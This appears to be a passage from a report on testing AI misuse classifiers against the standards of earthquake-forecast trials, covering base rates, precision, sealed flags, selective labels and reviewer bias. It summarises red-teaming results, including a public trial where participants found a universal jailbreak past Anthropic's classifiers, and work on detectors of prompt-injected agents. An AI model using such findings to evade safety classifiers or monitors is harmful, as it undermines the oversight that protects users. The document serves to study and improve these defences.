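No choice of test can make up for too few events. Suppose the reference forecast would catch 10% of target events, and a new system with the same number of alarms really catches 20%. The test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, depends on the number of events.

| Target events | Hits needed to pass | Chance of passing by luck | Chance that the better system passes |
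| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% |

With 20 events, the test misses the improvement 63% of the time, so a failed test is poor evidence that the system has no skill. Jackson suggested testing both hypotheses and accepting that the data may reject neither. In this example, five or more hits would reject the reference, and zero hits would reject the claim that the system catches 20%. One to four hits would reject neither, and that is the most likely outcome whichever hypothesis is true.

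A small test also exaggerates the skill of the systems that pass it. With 20 events, a system needs at least five hits, or 25%, to pass, so every system that passes appears at least two and a half times as good as the reference. The system in the example is only twice as good.

Large differences are much easier to detect. A system that caught half of all target events would pass the 20-event test more than 99% of the time. Twenty independent attacks are therefore enough to check a company's claim that its detector foresees most attacks. If four groups carried out all 20 attacks, the test would be closer to one with four events.

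### A protocol for misuse detectors

A company could adapt the CSEP procedure to its own flags. The table shows what a test of fraud detection might look like. The numbers are examples, but the company has to choose some before the test begins.

| Part of the test | Earthquake forecasting | Misuse detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target act | an earthquake in the official catalogue | the user sends a fraudulent request for money or passwords to a real person |
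| Severity | magnitude 4.95 or more | at least ten recipients, or a loss of $1,000 |
| Time limit | five years, or one day | 90 days after the flag |
| Population | a fixed map | every account active on the starting date, with linked accounts counted as one |
| Forecast | expected numbers submitted in advance | time-stamped flags, sealed each day with an outside centre |
| Version | fixed forecast or deposited code | fixed model, instructions and threshold |
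| Reference | a map of past earthquakes or an aftershock model | accounts with earlier violations, with the same number of flags |
| Judges | an independent catalogue | outside reviewers who don't know which accounts were flagged |
| End of the test | a set date | a set date, with at least 100 expected target acts |
| Publication | all forecasts and scores | hits, false alarms, estimated misses and undecided cases, whatever the result |

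The target is something the user does in the world, because a test that counts "messages our policy team considers fraudulent" would measure how often the detector agrees with its owner. The reviewers must not see the flags, because someone who knows that an account was flagged will read an ambiguous message less charitably.

Publishing misses is the hardest part because a company doesn't learn about every fraud, whereas seismologists learn about nearly every large earthquake. Take the company from earlier with 10 million accounts, whose classifier flags 50,000 accounts and catches 4,200 of 10,000 violators. If reviewers checked a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts, they would find about six of the 5,800 missed violators. Finding six would be consistent with about 2,200 to 13,000 total misses, so the classifier's recall could be anywhere from 24% to 66%. Reviewers could narrow this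 range by sampling more heavily from accounts that the classifier ranked just below its threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

Comparing the classifier with the reference rule takes far less work. When they agree on an account, both are right or both are wrong, so only the accounts on which they disagree affect the difference. If the two lists of 50,000 have 30,000 accounts in common, reviewers can check random samples from the 20,000 that only the classifier flagged and the 20,000 that only the rule flagged. This will show which method caught more violators, though it won't give either method's recall.

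The company should first rehearse the whole procedure on last year's records. Werner and colleagues ran their Italian forecasts on past earthquakes partly to check that the forecasts were what the modellers had intended, and partly to see how the tests behaved. A rehearsal might reveal that reviewers can't agree on what counts as a loss, or that a third of the cases are still undecided after 90 days. A rehearsal can't provide evidence of foresight, because the developers have already seen the data.

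For violent attacks, one company may never have 100 target events. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recommend testing earthquake forecasts worldwide because no single region has enough large earthquakes. AI companies could similarly adopt one definition of an attack and let one centre combine their results. The centre would need to find out which attackers had used the companies' products, probably with police help, and some users would reasonably object to that.

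Banning flagged users makes every version of this test harder, because a banned user may never get the chance to commit the act that would show whether the flag was right.

### Secrecy and frequent updates

A company might refuse such a test because publishing its flags or detection rules would help criminals avoid them. Sealing the flags mostly solves this. Each day the company publishes only a cryptographic hash of its list, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the list. It first adds a long random number to the list so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing. After the test, the centre checks the list against the hash and publishes the counts.

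A hash proves that a list existed on a certain day, but a company could hash twenty different lists and reveal only the most successful one. The centre therefore has to register every test before it starts and report any that the company abandons. Publishing results for each type of fraud would show criminals where detection is weak, so the centre may have to delay those figures or combine categories. The outside reviewers would also read private conversations, so there must be strict limits on who they are and what they can keep.

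Misuse detectors can be tested even if they change too often to freeze for 90 days. Earthquake forecasters also update their models, sometimes within hours of a large shock. Jackson's solution was to fix the rules for updating instead of the forecast, and CSEP does this by running deposited code on each day's new data. A detector that automatically retrains every week on newly confirmed cases could enter a test the same way. If engineers redesign it by hand, the company can keep the old version running in shadow mode until the test ends, recording its flags without acting on them.

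By then the old version may be of little practical interest. Unlike earthquake faults, criminals react to attempts to predict them and learn to avoid detectors, so a good result from the spring may no longer hold in the autumn. But a company can't assume that the newer version is better. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that in a CSEP pilot study of models that predict shaking intensity in Italy, some newer models built from more data did no better than older ones of the same form.

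A company that updates every month could instead test its detection team as a whole, by sealing the flags from whichever version is live and adding up the results over a year. With 20 target acts a month, the test would cover 240 a year, enough to detect a doubling of the hit rate almost every time. The result would describe the team's average performance over the year. Identifying which monthly version was responsible would still require separate tests with 20 events each.

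## How AI misuse classifiers are evaluated now

In published evaluations of AI misuse classifiers, researchers usually collect prompts or conversations, label each one harmful or harmless, and count how often the classifier agrees with the labels. These evaluations test detection rather than prediction because they don't track what users do next, as an earthquake forecasting trial tracks later earthquakes. Most also omit the base rate of misuse, don't compare the classifier with a simple rule, and don't test it on data from after the training period. All three matter even for detection.

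### The standard test

Researchers typically split the labelled cases into three parts. They train the classifier on the first part to give each case a risk score. They use the second part, the validation set, to choose a threshold, often the one at which the classifier flags 1% or 5% of harmless cases. They apply that threshold to the third part, the test set, and report recall. Many also report AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

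*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test at Google DeepMind, for a classifier meant to detect hacking requests. The classifier is a probe, a small model that runs on the internal activations of the chatbot it monitors, so it takes far less computing power than running a second language model on every prompt. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them. Much of the other harmless material came from Google's user traffic. The labels don't depend on who is asking, so "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack even if a student asks it.

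The probe the researchers selected missed 8.6% of short attacks but 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A single recall or false positive rate for such a system therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are rare. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, one missed attack would count as much as about 100. A developer who doesn't know how common attacks are can't tell how many false alarms the threshold treats as equal to one missed attack.

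### A probe that catches 93% of harmful chunks

In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for a similar probe built into its Beam model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested it on 6,282 traces. A trace is a record of an AI agent's whole session, including its reasoning and its use of software tools. About half the traces came from deployment and another third from automated red-teaming, in which one AI system tries to get another to do something harmful. Outside suppliers provided the rest.

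Language models produced all the labels. One model split each trace into chunks, each covering a single request, action or explanation. A model then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it only if every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict. The test left out unlabelled chunks, which probably made it easier than scoring real traffic, where a monitor has to handle ambiguous cases too.

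The researchers set each system's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless validation traces. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model monitoring the text of the same conversations, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The gap was much smaller for whole traces, where the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's advantage at this setting is therefore mostly in locating the harm within a trace.

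The probe was also trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test set, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy and processed each chunk once. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe having learned how the labelling models classify chunks. The labels also contain errors. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks from harmful traces that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many appeared harmful.

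The probe did worse on the deployment traces alone. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless validation traces, it flagged 72.7% of the harmful deployment traces and 1.32% of the harmless ones. (The match with Kimi K3's figure is a coincidence.) At the same threshold, it flagged 92.1% of the harmful traces from automated red-teaming and 0.21% of the harmless ones.

If 1 trace in 10,000 were harmful, then among 1,000,000 traces the probe would flag about 73 of the 100 harmful ones and about 13,200 of the harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.5%. Precision was about 98% in the deployment sample because nearly half of its traces were harmful. Such a sample is very unlikely to be a random draw from ordinary use.

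Precision also depends on what the harmless traffic looks like. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another data set, and at the stricter threshold it flagged three of them (0.09%). With that false positive rate and the same recall, precision would be about 7%. To know how many of its flags are right, a company has to measure false positives on a random sample of its own traffic.

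A test on isolated requests also showed how AUC can mislead. The probe had the highest AUC of any system in that test, 0.962, compared with 0.957 for the language model GLM-5.3 Flash. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while GLM caught 62.2% and flagged 0.27%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, precision would be about 0.3% for the probe and 2% for GLM, the reverse of their AUC ranking. The difference in precision is a rough estimate because the probe wrongly flagged only 15 requests and GLM only two.

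### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a different kind of figure. Its Constitutional Classifiers block answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them mainly on synthetic conversations, which Claude helps generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That was about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a new version, which ran in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025.

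Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop. But the 2025 figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, and the 2026 figure is the share of all queries that the new system would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for the earlier kind of system on production traffic. The new system's rate is a little under a third lower than that.

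The company's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The difference matters because the refusal rate q mixes correct and mistaken refusals:

q = pr + (1 − p)f

Here p is the share of queries that are dangerous, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. If dangerous queries are rare, f can't be much above 0.05%, so harmless queries are rarely refused. But precision could be almost anything. At this rate, the system refuses 500 of every 1,000,000 queries. Precision is 80% if 400 of those are dangerous and 1% if only five are. A system that refused one query in 2,000 at random would have the same refusal rate, so the rate can't be evidence of foresight, or even of detection.

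A low overall rate can also hide who gets refused. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. This is weak evidence about any one classifier, because LatchBio was describing its own benchmark and couldn't separate the classifiers from the rest of each system.

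Guardrails are hard to evaluate partly because the underlying model refuses requests too. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted refusals by a guardrail (a filter placed in front of the model) separately from refusals by the model itself. The guardrail accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of refusals, depending on what the test set-up allowed it to read. Reporting only total refusals would have credited all of them to the guardrail. Testers can avoid this by running the same prompts through the model without the guardrail.

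Anthropic doesn't know how many dangerous queries its real traffic contains, so it can't calculate recall on that traffic. Instead, it pays outsiders to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on an earlier one. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This comparison alone therefore doesn't establish that the new version is more robust, though it may well be. Anthropic also changed the underlying model and the rewards for attackers between the two tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

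A public trial in February 2025 was closer to a prospective test. Anthropic gave participants a week to get past its classifiers on eight forbidden questions, and it left the classifiers unchanged during the trial. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers had blocked more than 95% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help that a real attacker would lack. Even so, the trial exposed weaknesses that the synthetic prompts had not made obvious, and Anthropic published the result.

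### Two outside evaluations

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) created BELLS, a benchmark for comparing filters from different suppliers. They started with 990 prompts, many from public data sets, and added more than 5,000 disguised versions. They then tested five specialised products against six general-purpose models, which they simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

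All six general models scored higher overall than any of the specialised products. GPT-4 came first with 0.926. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the products, scored 0.820 and flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4. Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, apparently because they had learned to recognise the wording of known jailbreaks rather than harmful content.

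GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because Mariaccia and colleagues also used it to sort the prompts, after which human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline ones. Its false positive rate could be low partly because it had already classified the harmless prompts as harmless, although the researchers kept a separate evaluation set to limit this problem. The models are also old now, and later results are more mixed. In Google's test, a general Gemini model had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.0% against 2.6%), while Reflection AI's probe was better than general models at locating harm within a session.

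The basic comparison in BELLS, between a specialised product and an existing model asked one question, is still useful. Asking the model takes almost no development work, so a specialised product that can't beat it is hard to justify. Few evaluations of misuse classifiers include even this comparison.

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) audited one product, Tuteliq Detect, which platforms with young users can use to check messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The October 2026 audit used 2,332 test messages, about half of them harmful. Three language models wrote the messages from instructions that set each label in advance. A fourth model relabelled them without seeing the original labels, and Tuzhykov, the only human annotator, reviewed every case where its label differed or was uncertain. Many of the harmless messages, such as a real bank's warning about fraud, closely resembled harmful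 ones.

On English messages, the service caught between 85% and 94% of harmful cases, depending on the category, and flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless ones. Tuzhykov then calculated precision for a platform on which 1% of messages are harmful. In the three categories with any false alarms, it was between 18% and 36%:

| Category | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% of messages are harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
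| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% | 36% | 0.6% |

These estimates depend on only nine English messages that the service wrongly flagged. It flagged no harmless messages in the other three categories, but each category had fewer than 120, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be right on the same platform. The real figure could also be better than the one in the table, since ordinary messages are usually easier to recognise as harmless than messages deliberately written to look harmful.

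Tuzhykov also found signs that results on synthetic tests depend on which model wrote the messages. The service caught 94% of harmful messages written by Claude and 90% of those by Gemini, but 19 of 28 (68%) by Qwen, which wrote few of the test cases. The service also changed its decision on 3.2% of cases when Tuzhykov ran the same test three times. The firm that paid for the audit was working for Tuteliq's developer. The developer supplied free access and could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control.

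### Benchmarks that a few phrases can solve

A classifier can do well on a test without learning anything about harm if the harmful cases share some accidental feature. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked for this problem in detectors that watch for AI agents that have received malicious instructions, for instance from a web page, and started acting on them. The attacker is an outsider rather than the user, but researchers evaluate these detectors in much the same way as misuse classifiers.

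In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share to test performance when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues did this with their own detectors. A detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack. Changing only the harmless sessions could move its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

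They also tried a rule that searched for five fixed phrases, which had an AUC of 0.998 on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. A classifier that counted words scored 0.996 after training on other AgentDojo tasks. Without the five-phrase rule for comparison, that would look like an excellent result. After training on a different benchmark, the same type of classifier scored 0.52 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing.

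One ready-made monitor, trained on neither benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.930, but only about 10% of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions contained an attack. Before running this monitor, Abbasi and colleagues wrote down their predictions and hashed the plan. This is close to the sealing procedure an independent centre would use, though no outside body registered the plan.

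Other researchers have found similar shortcuts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests detectors of planted instructions, describes related work in which classifiers scored several points higher in AUC on standard splits of the data than when a whole data set was held out. Many of the features they relied on were specific to one data set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that one public collection of jailbreaks repeats the same request with different endings, so a detector could get hundreds of hits by recognising that one request. The paper introduces a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

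### Testing on later data

Security researchers have had a related problem when testing malware detectors. If they randomly split a collection of malicious programs into training and test sets, a detector may train on a variant from June and be tested on its predecessor from May. In real use, it would have to recognise the June variant before anyone had labelled it. Abbasi and colleagues cite two earlier works on such flaws. TESSERACT showed how biased splits inflate the results of malware classifiers, and Arp and colleagues catalogued common pitfalls in security research, including unrepresentative samples and accidental cues.

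*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreak detection on chatbot requests in time order. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and checked the jailbreak labels by hand. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have hidden this decline, because the detector would have trained on examples from every month.

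When the detector retrained every week on its own earlier verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This kind of retraining works if jailbreaks change gradually, but it can fail on an entirely new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues also had to simulate part of the timing from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. The detector's performance could decline faster against attackers who were.

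*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) addresses the same problem by monitoring the stream of prompts for a change in the kind of attack, so that staff would know when to recalibrate the classifier. It also warns against running an ordinary significance test after every prompt and stopping at the first positive result, since repeated tests produce too many false alarms.

Few of the other evaluations from 2025 and 2026 put their data in time order. Google tested its probe on new kinds of prompt, and Reflection AI kept related conversations together when splitting its data, but neither describes a split by date. Their methods can expose some weaknesses, but they don't measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on safeguards for its more capable models that the safeguards' effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt.

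| Evaluation | Source of cases | Who labelled them | Later test data? | Simple comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kramár and colleagues | Expert collections, user traffic, generated prompts | Mainly experts | No split by date described | Linear probes |
| Alfano and colleagues | Deployment, red-teaming, suppliers | Language models | No split by date described | Other probes and language models |
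| Cunningham and colleagues | Red-teaming and live traffic | Language models graded the attacks, nobody labelled the traffic | Yes, for traffic | Earlier classifiers |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | Public data sets and disguised versions | GPT-4 and two experts | No | One question to a general model |
| Tuzhykov | Synthetic messages | Fixed instructions, a model and one person | New cases, but not in time order | None |
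| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak collections and user chats | Researchers | Yes | A detector that never retrains |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Two agent benchmarks | The benchmarks' own rules | No, but a second benchmark | Five fixed phrases |

None of these published evaluations compared a classifier with a list of accounts that had broken the rules before, which is the closest equivalent of the automatic alarm. Most couldn't have, because their test cases are separate prompts or sessions with no account history.

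### Filters and second-stage review

That gap doesn't matter for many uses of a classifier. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent doesn't need to predict whether the user would have made one. The instructions are dangerous to give out, and an honest user who is refused by mistake usually loses only one answer. The filter's developer should show that it blocks dangerous answers, leaves harmless ones alone and withstands new attempts to get around it. The developer would need different evidence to claim that each blocked request came from someone preparing an attack.

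Low precision is also tolerable in an early stage if the next stage takes little computing power. In Anthropic's shadow test, a probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which cleared more than 99% of the queries it received. The combined system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The probe's false alarms used some computing power, but users wouldn't have noticed them. The whole system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single larger classifier that read everything.

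Two stages help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the weights for the combination on the test set, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well. Google also got a lower error rate when its probe passed about 8% of prompts to a Gemini model than when it used either one alone, but the margins of error were wide.

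Human review can also work at low precision if there are few enough flags. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious software packages. On PyPI, the main public library of Python code, it raised 2.48 correct alarms and 2.18 false ones a day. At one company, it raised 46 alarms in 37 days, all of them false because nobody attacked the company's packages. Precision was zero, but the researchers considered the workload reasonable because an engineer needed only a few minutes a day to check the alarms.

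Reflection AI's probe would need a more selective second stage. In the example with 1 harmful trace in 10,000, the probe flags about 13,300 traces per million. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 440 hours. Suppose a second classifier screened them first and kept 90% of the harmful ones. For half of the remaining flags to be right, it would have to clear 99.5% of the harmless traces that the probe had already misclassified as harmful. People would then have about 130 traces to review, which would take a little over four hours.

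## When acting on a flag hides the outcome

Seismologists can test a forecast by waiting and counting earthquakes, because the forecast doesn't affect whether they happen. A company that closes a flagged user's account or calls the police learns much less by waiting. If no attack follows, its records look the same whether the user was harmless or the company prevented an attack.

Hospitals have this problem too. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that medical predictions, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. A standard evaluation then counts the warning as a false alarm. The model appears less accurate when treatment works better,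 so a hospital could abandon a model that was saving patients.

### Two possible outcomes, one observation

Every flagged user has one outcome if the company acts and another if it doesn't. The company can observe only one of them.

| Account | What the company can observe | What it can't observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, and the company acts | whether the user causes harm anyway | whether the user would have caused harm if left alone |
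| Flagged, but the company doesn't act | whether the user causes harm | whether acting would have prevented it |
| Not flagged | harm that somebody traces to the account | harm that nobody traces |

If bans prevent a share e of the harm that flagged users would otherwise have caused, then

observed precision = true precision × (1 − e)

Suppose a company bans 1,000 users and 20 of them commit fraud anyway, so the observed precision is 2%. If bans never work, the true precision was also 2%. If bans stop 80% of fraud, the true precision was 10%, and if they stop 98%, it was 100%. The company can't tell these cases apart without separate evidence about how well bans work. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses such ranges of possible values mathematically and works out which additional outcomes would narrow them most for a given cost.

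Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the common example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them.

Missing outcomes can also spoil retraining. If a company labels every banned user who caused no further harm as harmless, it trains the classifier to treat bans that prevented harm as mistakes. If it trains only on the accounts it left open, the classifier gets no examples of the kind of user the company bans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small mathematical example in which training on such a filtered sample produces a model arbitrarily far from the one trained on complete data.

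Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital therefore denies them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. Something similar could happen with a misuse classifier that flagged one group of users more often than others. Reviewers would read more of that group's conversations and find more violations there, and retraining would raise the group's scores further.

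Good accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't prove that a system helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk ones well. It also shows that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing. If 10% of flagged users committed fraud before a company began banning them and 10% still do, the classifier is as accurate as before, but the bans haven't reduced fraud among flagged users.

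### Misses that nobody looks for

Companies mostly review the cases their software flags. Medical statisticians use the term "verification bias" for the resulting error, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it to 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But if the people with a biopsy are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The scan then caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a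 recall of 57%.

This correction is very unstable when reviewers find few misses. If reviewers had found two cancers instead of five in the 40 biopsies, the corrected recall would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of about 100 patients who all had the definitive test would have been as precise.

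The correction also assumes that the decision to check someone depends only on the test result. This assumption fails if a company checks unflagged accounts after other users complain about them, because those accounts are probably worse than other unflagged accounts.

If nobody checks unflagged accounts, the records contain no misses, so any classifier appears to have 100% recall. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoided mistaking this for real recall. They ran detectors for worrying chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions, on several outside data sets. People checked only the flagged responses, so the paper states that recall and prevalence couldn't be estimated on those data sets.

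Bans distort recall in the opposite direction. Suppose 200 users intend to commit fraud, the classifier flags 100 of them, and bans stop 80 of those. The records will contain 120 frauds, 20 of them by flagged users, so recall will appear to be 17% instead of 50%. A company that bans flagged users and ignores everyone else makes both errors and has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### A violation is not an attack

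Reviewers usually decide whether a user broke a rule, so even a large number of confirmed violations is weak evidence of how many people would have caused harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic had reported for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so some of these users may have done nothing dangerous.

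Appeals can't show what a banned user would have done next. A successful appeal can show that the company misapplied its policy, but many wrongly banned users may never appeal.

### Reviewers who can see the flag

Human review is a weak check on a classifier if the reviewers know what it decided. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect by having 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and a control group saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided which labels were correct.

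GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the control group's labels, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. They also changed the findings. The control group found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 of 200 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's labels found it in 19.

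These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and trained investigators may be harder to sway. But judging whether a threat is serious is also subjective. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias, agreement between annotators working blind and a language model was 0.79. It rose to 0.97 after the annotators reviewed the disputed cases with the model's verdict and reasoning in front of them. The paper rightly warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

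The remedy is to give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without telling them which are which. The unflagged ones have to look similar on the surface, or reviewers will guess. This means paying people to read many harmless conversations, and it still can't show what a banned user would have done without the ban.

### Users who adapt

A banned user can open a second account, as the suspect in the Canadian mass shooting did, or move to another company's chatbot. Users who keep their accounts can rephrase their requests until the flags stop. In each case the company sees less misuse on the original account and may conclude that its response worked.

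Adaptation also affects the simple rules that a classifier has to beat. A list of earlier violators is a strong reference forecast if most of them keep their accounts. If the company bans everyone after one violation, the list will contain few active accounts and miss those who return under new ones. A classifier could then appear to gain skill over the rule without improving. Testers can reduce this problem by linking accounts that share a device or payment card, but careful offenders will avoid such links, and some links will join different people who share a household device.

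### Correcting a flag rate for precision

Even a company that only wants to know how common misuse is can't rely on the number of flags. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched about 1.5 million user messages for insults, threats, jailbreaks and other mistreatment of chatbots. They used a list of word patterns and the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation software. At least one of the two methods flagged 3.00% of messages. They then checked a sample of flags from each group and multiplied the number of flags in that group by the share of the sample that was correct.

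| Flagged by | Messages | Measured precision | Estimated real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation software only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

The corrected total is 0.90% of all messages, less than a third of the raw rate. Profanity was the kind of mistreatment with the most word-list matches, but only 11.5% of the checked matches were real, so jailbreaks and sexual coercion appeared more common after the correction.

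A language model did most of the checking. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's answers and agreed with them 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Those items covered only one of the eight word-pattern categories. The messages came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models and often try to provoke them, so 0.90% isn't a base rate for ordinary chatbot use.

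Correcting for precision removes false alarms from the count but doesn't add missed cases. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases. If those 29 were typical, missed cases would make up about 13% of all messages, far more than the detectors flagged. The sample is tiny. The missed cases also fit a broader definition that isn't limited to abuse of the chatbot, so the 13% can't be added to the flag rate. Still, the true rate under that definition could be several times the flag rate.

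OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for even rarer conversations. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that small measurement differences can change such figures considerably, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

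A calculation shows why. The formula for a refusal rate, q = pr + (1 − p)f, applies to any flag rate, and solving it for the true prevalence gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose software flags 0.15% of users and has a recall of 80%. If its false positive rate is 0.01%, the true prevalence is 0.18%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the prevalence is 0.06%, and at 0.14% it is only 0.01%. All three rates would look excellent on a benchmark, but the highest prevalence estimate is 14 times the lowest. OpenAI's announcement gives no false positive rate for its estimates, so readers can't make this correction.

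### Random audits and the rule of three

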